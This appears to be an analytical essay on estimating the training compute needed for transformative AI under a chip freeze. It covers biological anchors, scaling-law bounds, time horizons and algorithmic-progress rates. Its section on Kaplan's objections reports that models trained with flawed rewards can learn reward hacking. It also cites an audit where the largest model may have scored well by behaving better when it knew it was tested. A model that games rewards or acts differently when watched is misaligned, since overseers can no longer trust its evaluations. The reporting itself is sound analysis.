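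The genome anchor keeps the speed of 10^16 FLOP per second but assumes far fewer parameters, 7.5 × 10^8, which is the number of bytes in the human genome. Its rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and engineers might find a similar shortcut. The horizon is long, about five years (1.7 × 10^8 seconds). At one data point per parameter, the total is 10^16 × 1.7 × 10^8 × 7.5 × 10^8 ≈ 1.3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra's full calculation has a median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

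Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network. On a more favourable reading, the genome only measures how many long-horizon examples an ordinary network would need. But on either reading, training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person should have cost less than $3 million in 2020, and nobody had done it.

The highest anchor is the computation needed to repeat the whole evolution of nervous systems. Animals with nerve cells appeared roughly 600 million years (about 10^16 seconds) ago. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10,000 operations a second, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10^25 operations a second, and 10^41 over the whole period.

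Engineers could probably develop intelligence with less computation than simulating evolution would require. Evolution's populations were far larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. AlphaStar used less computation than it would take to simulate one second of evolution, and it could do much more than the jellyfish-like animals that evolution started with.

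Cotra then gave each anchor a weight, the probability that the smallest sufficient amount of computation lies in that anchor's range.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's operations up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
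| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, typically about a year per data point | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

The weights are judgments. Cotra regarded the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default and thought there was an 80% chance that it or something requiring less compute would work. Cotra allowed that someone else might reasonably put that chance at about a third.

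### The anchors beside the training ceilings

The next table divides each requirement by each of the three 16-bit ceilings for December 2026. A figure below 1 means the run would fit under that ceiling. The comparison does not account for software improvements since 2020.

| Anchor | One site (3.8 × 10^27) | One developer (2.4 × 10^28) | The whole world (1.7 × 10^29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
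| Short horizon | 2,600 | 420 | 59 |
| Genome | 790,000 | 130,000 | 18,000 |
| Medium horizon | 7.9 million | 1.3 million | 180,000 |
| Long horizon | 26 billion | 4.2 billion | 590 million |
| Evolution | 26 trillion | 4.2 trillion | 590 billion |

Only the lifetime anchor is below any of the ceilings. It is below the ceilings for one developer's chips and for all the world's chips, but slightly above the ceiling for the largest single site. Before Cotra's upward correction, it would have been below that one too. The short-horizon anchor is 59 times the ceiling for all the world's chips. Even if all those chips trained in 8-bit precision for a full year, the run would be about eight times too small.

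The result is less clear-cut than the medians suggest, because the distributions around them are very wide. When Cotra removed the runs that companies could already afford, the short-horizon distribution lost about 10% of its probability and the lifetime distribution about 30%. If both are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, losses of that size imply that about a quarter of the corrected short-horizon distribution and about 60% of the lifetime one lie below the world ceiling. Multiplied by Cotra's weights, these shares add up to about 8%, and the lower ends of the other distributions would add a few percentage points. So on Cotra's 2020 view, there was roughly a one-in-ten chance that the whole frozen stock of chips could train transformative AI with 2020 software.

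### The forecasts and their revisions

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's draft forecasts a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The 2100 figure is not higher partly because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if the requirement exceeded every anchor.

In 2022 Cotra brought the median forward by about ten years, to 2040, and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Some of the reasons affected only the dates. For example, computing in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than the draft had assumed. Other reasons lowered the requirement itself. Cotra had originally pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. By 2022, automating most AI research seemed enough, because the resulting systems would quickly develop better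 ones. A model that has to master only one field can probably be smaller.

Cotra's revision also gave separate weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. The horizon would then be about one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for the short-horizon anchor. Dividing that anchor's median compute requirement by 32 gives about 3 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. This is less than twice the 16-bit ceiling of the world's frozen chip stock and slightly below its 8-bit ceiling of 3.5 × 10^29 FLOP.

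Cotra's latest forecasts rely on measured AI performance, not comparisons with the brain. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and expected the best agents to complete 24-hour software tasks about half the time by then. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already estimated to complete 12-hour tasks at that rate. In March, Planned Obsolescence raised the year-end forecast for task length to more than 100 hours. It kept the chance of full automation by then at 10%, but called it much more likely within three to five years.

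Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built on the draft in a 2023 model of how quickly AI might take off. He kept Cotra's basic comparison between a requirement and a growing supply of effective compute, and added a feedback loop in which AI systems that still fall short of the requirement speed up the research that brings it closer. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

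John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with newer data from Epoch AI, and the model's forecast moved to 2030. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold a year, mainly because software improved much faster than either assumed. The forecast moved because of these growth rates, so the change isn't evidence that the estimated requirement was too high. The 2030 date also doesn't apply under a freeze, because more computing contributed a factor of 3.6 to that annual growth and better software only a factor of 3.

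### Objections to the method

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model added little to the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. With enough decades of exponential growth, even the evolution anchor becomes affordable. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that this one has held so far. A freeze would break that assumption. The forecast dates would then no longer hold, but the requirements in the table still would, because they don't depend on chip prices.

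Other critics objected to the spread of the anchors, which cover 13 orders of magnitude. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* reports that David Roodman, who reviewed the draft in April 2020, mainly criticised its ecumenical approach. Mixing so many rival accounts produces a distribution that rules out very little. Cotra mixes them on the grounds that they are competing explanations and nobody can say which is right. If they were independent measurements of the same number, it would make more sense to combine them into a narrower estimate that gave the most weight to the most precise ones.

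Astral Codex Ten points out that the extremes roughly cancel, so the forecast hardly changes if it uses only the brain-sized network and a horizon of hours to days. That is a good defence of a median date, but it is less useful for judging a freeze. The risk that a freeze fails comes from the low-compute end of the distribution, and the high-compute anchors do not reduce that risk if a method that needs little compute works.

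Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, rejected estimates based on biology in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the computation in brains or in evolution does not bound what engineers will need, because an artificial system may work entirely differently. Astral Codex Ten compares the kind of change he expected to the invention of the aeroplane, which people could not build in 1900 but could in 1920. Steady improvement in existing methods would not signal such a discovery in advance. Yudkowsky also argued that if current methods were decades from success, researchers would probably find better ones in the meantime.

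Karnofsky answered critics of the method in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms but still finds the anchors useful as rough limits on when transformative AI might arrive. Astral Codex Ten finds that no new paradigm had displaced deep learning by early 2026 and that progress had stayed smooth and measurable, as Cotra's method requires. But Yudkowsky's expectation of AI well before 2050 now looks like the better forecast, even though existing methods improved faster than expected and no new one was needed.

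Yudkowsky's objection matters for a freeze because it mainly weakens the anchors as lower limits. They are still fairly good evidence that some amount of computation would be enough. If evolution produced human intelligence with 10^41 operations, a well-designed search of that size has a good chance of doing so too. But a freeze can keep transformative AI out of reach only if smaller amounts would fail, and the fact that a brain or a species took a certain amount of computation doesn't show that a machine needs as much. The only firm lower limit in Cotra's draft is the 10^23 FLOP of AlphaStar's training run, which doesn't come from biology. Cotra chose it because companies had already trained models of that size and none had transformed the economy.

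## Estimating the requirement from training loss and benchmarks

A second family of estimates uses data from trained models instead of brains, which are indirect evidence about how much computation a machine needs. Developers have trained many models of different sizes and recorded how performance improves with computation. A forecaster can fit a curve to those records, choose a level of performance that seems transformative, and read off the FLOP at which the curve reaches it. Forecasters measure performance by either pretraining loss or test scores.

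### From loss to imitation

Chinchilla, the 2022 study that changed the rule for training data, also produced a formula for loss:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the loss per token, where a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because the next word in a text cannot be predicted with certainty. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. Epoch AI sets A at 306, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

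In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used this law in a method called the Direct Approach, which puts an upper bound on the computation needed to imitate a human expert. A perfect imitator would have to bring its loss down to E, which would take infinite computation. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* therefore requires only that the loss come close to E, so the bound depends on how close it must come.

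Barnett and Besiroglu answer it with an imaginary judge, who reads a text and tries to work out whether an expert or the model wrote it. Each token gives an ideal judge L − E units of evidence on average. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, which takes ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units. Human judges are slower and need s times as many tokens. The number of tokens they have to read before they can reliably recognise the model is therefore roughly

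**k = s × 2.2 / (L − E)**

Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the target, reasoning that an AI whose work matched real scientific papers would probably be transformative. In an internal poll, its staff put k between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens with 80% confidence, which implies a median of about 21,000. Their median for s was 53.

1. **Loss.** The model's loss may exceed E by 53 × 2.2 / 21,000 ≈ 0.0055.
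2. **Division.** The cheapest run attributes 45% of that excess to limited model size and 55% to limited data. These shares come from minimising N × D.
3. **Parameters.** Solving 306/N^0.34 = 0.0025 gives N ≈ 9.2 × 10^14.
4. **Data.** Solving 411/D^0.28 = 0.0030 gives D ≈ 2.1 × 10^18 tokens.
5. **Total.** Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run needs 6 × N × D ≈ 1.2 × 10^34 FLOP.

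This is close to Cotra's median of 3 × 10^34 for the medium-horizon anchor, and about 70,000 times the world's 16-bit training ceiling for December 2026. Because the result is an upper bound, Epoch AI lowers it by taking the number of orders of magnitude between it and 10^25 FLOP, roughly the largest run of the time, and multiplying that number by five-sevenths. The next table shows the same calculation for texts of different lengths.

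| Tokens the judge has to read | Permitted excess loss | Upper bound (FLOP) | After the correction (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.058 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 5,600 | 0.021 | 2.1 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^28 |
| 21,000 | 0.0055 | 1.2 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 222,000 | 0.0005 | 5 × 10^40 | 2 × 10^36 |

Epoch AI estimates that a typical paper is 5,600 tokens long. The corrected requirement is about a third of the world ceiling, even with 2023 software, if the model only has to pass for an expert over the length of one paper. It rises to about 180 times the ceiling if the model has to do so over the length of four.

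### How much the assumptions matter

The answer varies so much because the exponents in the scaling law are small. Halving the permitted excess loss multiplies the computation by about 90. Epoch AI calls the slowdown factor s perhaps its most subjective input, and its staff's guesses ranged from about 10 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th. With the other inputs at their central values, a factor of 10 gives an upper bound of 7 × 10^38 FLOP, and a factor of 290 gives 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

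A high value of s also makes the bound less meaningful. It lowers the requirement by assuming that judges miss many of the differences between the model's work and an expert's. If they miss serious mistakes, a model could pass the test without being able to do science.

The scaling law is uncertain too. Epoch AI gives α and β a standard deviation of 0.05 each. Raising both by that amount lowers the central bound from 10^34 to about 2 × 10^29, and lowering both raises it to about 4 × 10^40. This range exaggerates the error somewhat, since a fit with different exponents would also have different values of A and B. But the calculation also extrapolates the law more than ten orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla's training run and assumes far more fresh text than the internet contains.

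Even with perfect inputs, the Direct Approach would give only what Epoch AI calls a soft upper bound on the training compute required. Automating good reasoning may take less compute than training a model to copy people. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* also points out that a model can be better than any human at a task and still be easy to distinguish from one. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold. Like the biological anchors, the method therefore sets no lower limit on the compute required, which is a weakness when judging a freeze.

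The Direct Approach, combined with forecasts of spending, chips and software, gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI. Like Cotra's dates, that date would not hold under a freeze.

### Two measures of capability

Forecasters who use benchmark scores don't have to work out what a given loss means in practice. But most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, so forecasters prefer two broader measures.

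The first is the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI agent. It fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human completion time and finds the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours. The measure has no maximum score, and its unit, human working time, is meaningful outside the test.

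METR's longer tasks also tend to need more specialised knowledge and harder reasoning, according to *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*. Performance on them therefore does not isolate the ability to work for a long time. An agent might fail a ten-hour task because it lacks the knowledge, in which case it would also have failed a one-hour task of the same kind.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who have sat different papers. In its simplest form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

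**1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))**

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and a how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the scores together places models and benchmarks on the same scale. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a model can then get a score without taking every test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, has a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150.

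The single score hides differences between fields. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Claude models are better programmers and worse mathematicians than their overall scores suggest. An ECI point also has no natural meaning, so nobody can tell from the scale alone what score an AI would need to transform the economy.

### Separating computation from software

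To estimate how training loss or benchmark scores depend on computation, we have to compare models that share the same software and differ only in size. Newer models used better software as well as more computation, so plotting every leading model since 2019 would overstate how much of the improvement came from computation.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) made this comparison in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* to check their model of how slower growth in computing would affect AI agents. They used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. They measured the Llama models' time horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

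This gave 30 data points, to which they fitted parallel lines of the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training computation, one for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left over by the lines' different starting levels (R² = 0.906). But the largest models fell somewhat below their lines, so the gains seemed to be levelling off.

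Part of the reason may be that Meta trained the Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so the largest had relatively little data for its size and wasted some of its computation. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by using the Chinchilla formula to estimate each model's loss and the smallest training run that could have reached it. With the adjusted figures, R² rose to 0.949. A curve that flattens as computation grows fitted better, with an R² of 0.972, but it had an extra parameter to adjust. The researchers do not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two model families and shows some sign of diminishing returns.

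The slope was about 0.454, so ten times the computation multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 (10^0.454). Doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the computation.

### Reading off a requirement

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's disclosures. The requirements below are rough estimates that start from 10^26 FLOP, which is probably too high, and assume the software of early 2026.

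| Target horizon at 50% success | Increase in computation | Requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (two working weeks) | 65-fold | 6.5 × 10^27 |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 330-fold | 3.3 × 10^28 |
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 78,000-fold | 7.8 × 10^30 |

The first requirement is well below 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP, the 16-bit ceiling for one developer in December 2026. The second is slightly above that ceiling, and the third is 46 times the ceiling for the whole world. The result therefore depends on the choice of target, which the data can't determine. If agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks could manage projects of any size, as Cotra suggested they might, the first row is relevant. Otherwise the last row is a better guide.

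Requiring agents to work "reliably" also raises the requirement, since a company can't depend much on agents that fail half the time. An agent's horizon at 80% success is shorter than its horizon at 50%, and if it were a fifth as long, every requirement in the table would be about 35 times larger.

The plot of successive models would have given much lower figures. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research computing and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. A forecaster who attributed the longer horizons to computation alone would conclude that a one-month horizon needed only 14 times the computation, instead of 330 times. That lower figure already includes the effect of software progress, so multiplying the training ceiling by the algorithmic multiplier would count the same progress twice.

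### Where benchmark curves fail

A benchmark stops being informative once models can answer nearly all of it. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. A straight line through the first two scores would soon have passed 100%, while a curve through the last few would make it look as if AI had almost stopped improving. The ECI reduces this problem by adding harder tests as models master the old ones, but it needs a steady supply of them.

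Extrapolating the index is still risky. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the three Llama 3.1 models scores of 115.5, 125.1 and 127.7, from smallest to largest. All three trained on the same text, so their training computation was roughly proportional to their number of parameters. The score rose by 10.2 points per tenfold increase in computation from the smallest model to the middle one, but by only 3.5 from the middle one to the largest.

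The largest Llama model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone using these scores to estimate the computation needed for a score of 150 would have gotten 6 × 10^27 FLOP at the faster rate and 10^32 at the slower rate. The error ranges on the three scores overlap, so the scores are barely evidence for one rate over the other.

GPT-5 reached an ECI score of 150 in August 2025. A training run of even the lower estimated size would have occupied OpenAI's entire fleet, as it stood at the end of that year, for 100 days, so the actual run was almost certainly much smaller. The curve described how Llama's performance changed with size under Meta's 2024 methods. It did not account for the gains from reinforcement learning, which had become a large part of how developers trained their best models by the time of GPT-5's release. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April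 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers began using more reinforcement learning.

### Pachocki's case for loss

Because benchmarks have so many faults, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using loss to measure progress again. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from being trained to predict a very large body of data. Predicting data well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well. On this view, the techniques that developers add later mainly harness that intelligence, so the best way to track progress is to measure how well models predict.

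His measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each token. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Unlike a benchmark, the loss doesn't saturate when models get every question right. It can also give early warning of abilities nobody has yet thought to test, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

On OpenAI's test text, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the text is code from OpenAI's own codebase, and that loss on it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Pachocki expects further transformative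 capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him admitting that he does not know what the new capabilities will be.

Using a scaling law to convert a loss threshold into FLOP requires an estimate of E, the part of the loss that no model can remove. In November 2026, OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. Under Chinchilla's exponents, reaching 0.70 would take about 2.6 times as much computation if E for OpenAI's test text were 0.50, and 25 times as much if E were 0.65. Nobody outside OpenAI has the data to estimate E, and the exponents for OpenAI's current methods may differ from Chinchilla's.

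Even an accurate conversion would leave the link between loss and capability uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The Direct Approach avoids this problem by defining its target as imitation, but developers have not trained their best models to be perfect imitators.

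### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December 2026. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and helps developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection is that loss leaves out the improvement from reinforcement learning. The figures he published, which 机器之心 reports in detail, show the improvement that loss misses. The capability scores in them come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

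| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable, because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Within each company, though, a lower loss did not reliably go with a higher score. The three Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, yet their scores rose by more than ten points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a limit on loss set between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the higher-scoring o3.

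An estimate of the requirement would have been wrong in the same way. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the score rose by 10 points while the loss fell by 0.028. At that rate, a model would need a loss of about 0.842 to score 149, but OpenAI's o3 reached that score with a loss of 0.902.

Pachocki could reply that reinforcement learning only brought out abilities that pretraining had already created. The figures are consistent with that, but even if he were right, that wouldn't justify a fixed threshold, because models with the same loss would still have different capabilities depending on how well developers could draw them out. The figures also don't show that o3 took less computation to train than a larger pretrained model with the same score, because they leave out the computation used for reinforcement learning.

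Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse. They could change how they finish pretraining, or train the model partly on some other objective, without harming the final product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. But to make a model look worse on a broad capability index, developers would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

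He also warns that a limit on loss would encourage companies to combine smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning. He considers this riskier because a model trained on flawed rewards can learn to pursue high scores at the expense of what its developers want. His preliminary evidence is Anthropic's audits of four models that entered the later stages of training together. On a misalignment scale where lower is better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have scored better partly because it behaved well under observation.

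In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how much capability can rise without lower loss. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's ECI from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained overall. The fit was good (R² = 0.90), but Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, models whose pretraining never improved would still gain the 20 points that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 in about three years, provided developers had enough chips for the reinforcement learning.

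## Adjusting old estimates for better software

Cotra's anchors give the computation that transformative AI would take with the methods of 2020. A developer caught by the reference freeze would have the methods of December 2026, which need much less computation for the same result. Before comparing an anchor with a training ceiling, we have to divide it by the algorithmic multiplier for the years in between:

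**requirement with 2026 software = requirement with 2020 software ÷ multiplier from 2020 to 2026**

A requirement of 10^34 FLOP, which lies between the medians of the genome and medium-horizon anchors, would fall by a factor of 3^6 = 729 over six years if software improved threefold a year. The new requirement, about 1.4 × 10^31 FLOP, is still about 270 times the world ceiling for the end of 2025 (5.2 × 10^28 FLOP) and about 80 times the ceiling for December 2026. If software improved tenfold a year, the requirement would fall by a factor of a million, to 10^28 FLOP. A training run of that size would have needed a fifth of the world's chips at the end of 2025, and a year later it would need less than half of one developer's chips.

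Any error in the annual rate compounds six times, so doubling the rate makes the multiplier 64 times larger. Researchers have measured the rate in several ways, and their results differ by much more than a factor of two.

### Estimates from past language models

The threefold figure is a rounded version of a result by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the scores of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts, along with each model's size and the amount of data it had learned from. They then fitted a version of Chinchilla's loss formula in which parameters and data both become more productive over time. A model with N parameters in year Y performs like a model with

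**N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))**

parameters in the base year Y₀, where a is the yearly growth rate of parameter efficiency. Data has a similar term with its own growth rate. Because training computation is proportional to parameters times data, the two rates add up to the growth rate of the multiplier.

On this estimate, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives almost the same range, two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. Over six years, the central estimate compounds to a 380-fold improvement, and the interval runs from 33-fold to 66,000-fold.

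The central estimate could be too high. Newer models were usually larger as well as better designed, so a statistical fit can easily misattribute gains from size to software. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison in the data shows one that large, because nobody in 2014 was training models big enough to compare. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for the link between size and date may shrink the total about tenfold. The gain would then be about 2.4-fold per year.

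It could also be too low for our purpose, because it covers only pretraining and so misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Those gains account for much of o3's lead over GPT-4o, according to Lorica in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though such models cost much more to run. Combining that one-off gain with six years of threefold annual progress gives a multiplier of about 7,300, or 4.4-fold a year.

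### Estimates from benchmark scores

Benchmark scores reflect both stages of training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, the forerunner of the ECI, and related each model's capability C to its training computation F:

**C = k × ln F + b**

The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra computation when the software stays the same. The researchers estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models. The remaining term, b, measures software quality. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With an average k of 0.168 and a yearly Δb of 0.297, that factor is about six.

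The answer depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families imply rates of fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and the full range of results is 1 to 50. Llama 3.1's rate is so high because its larger models gained relatively little from their extra computation, so the method credits software with more of other developers' progress. The researchers are more suspicious of that family's result but had no strong reason to leave it out. When they used the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable ones, they got ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

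Some published figures are higher still. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year. A very high rate can result from comparing an inefficiently trained old model with whichever later model matches it using the least compute. The later model may also have been trained on the outputs of a much larger one, a technique called distillation, in which case its own training run is only part of the compute needed to produce it. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their benchmark study for this reason.

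Prices are an even worse guide. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of a fixed level of capability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. Cheaper hardware and commercial pricing explain part of the fall. Developers also use more computation in training so that the model needs less to run. Using 10 to 100 times as much in training can cut the computation for running the model about tenfold, which lowers the price users pay but makes the training run larger. After adjusting for hardware, the paper finds a rate close to the one from pretraining.

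### Retraining with old and new methods

Researchers can train small models with old and new methods and compare them directly, rather than fitting curves to other people's models. Patel and Han (2026) did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took the published training recipe and public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest collection held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest collections draw on the whole web, with trained filters selecting the text that improves a model most.

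Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because the models had learned from different data and couldn't be compared by loss. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold over the six years, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they reduced it roughly 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

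This is slower than any of the central estimates above, but the largest of these runs used a ten-millionth of the computation in a run of 10^26 FLOP. Patel and Han doubt that either number holds for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it learns much more from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text without much harm. The recipes, however, may matter more than the 3.7-fold figure suggests. Many of the changes mainly let developers use more computation, by keeping large runs from breaking down or running out of memory, and an experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't measure that benefit. Patel and Han also left out reinforcement learning and the unpublished methods of the leading companies.

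### Improvements that depend on scale

An improvement is scale-dependent if the proportion of computation it saves depends on the size of the run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token, might cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. An experimenter at the smaller size would barely notice the saving.

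Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 on small models and could account for a combined efficiency gain of less than 10-fold. Adding other papers' estimates for the innovations they hadn't tested brought the total to under 100-fold, far short of the 22,000-fold in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. So they trained a range of sizes of both the LSTM, the standard network before 2017, and the transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's language models. The transformer's advantage was larger when the target was harder. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

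This trend gives early transformers a 352-fold advantage when extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is typical of notable models in 2023. Training on the balance of parameters and data that Chinchilla recommends multiplies this by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, most of it from the transformer. The extrapolation is long, since the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope would change the result a lot.

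If this account is right, the historical average is a poor guide to the years after 2020. The transformer dates from 2017, so Cotra's requirements already assume it, and dividing them by a rate that includes the transformer counts it twice. Without it, only the factors of 3.7 and 2.6 remain, which multiply to about tenfold up to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues leave gains from better data and reasoning out of that total. Multiplying it by Patel and Han's 12-fold for data and the tenfold for reasoning models gives about 1,200-fold, or 3.2-fold a year over six years. This estimate is rough because the factors come from different periods and sizes of run, and it omits any improvement in network design since 2023. But it shows that a rate of about threefold a year is possible without counting the transformer.

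Scale dependence can also make the multiplier too low. The anchors describe runs far larger than any that researchers have used to measure progress. In Davidson's example, the saving from mixture of experts grows 3.6-fold between 10^20 FLOP and 10^25 FLOP, about the size of a recent training run. If it grew as much again by 10^30, the saving would be about 15-fold. Other improvements may save less as runs grow, as Patel and Han suspect of data filtering. A multiplier therefore applies only to a particular size of run, and nobody has measured one at the size of the anchors.

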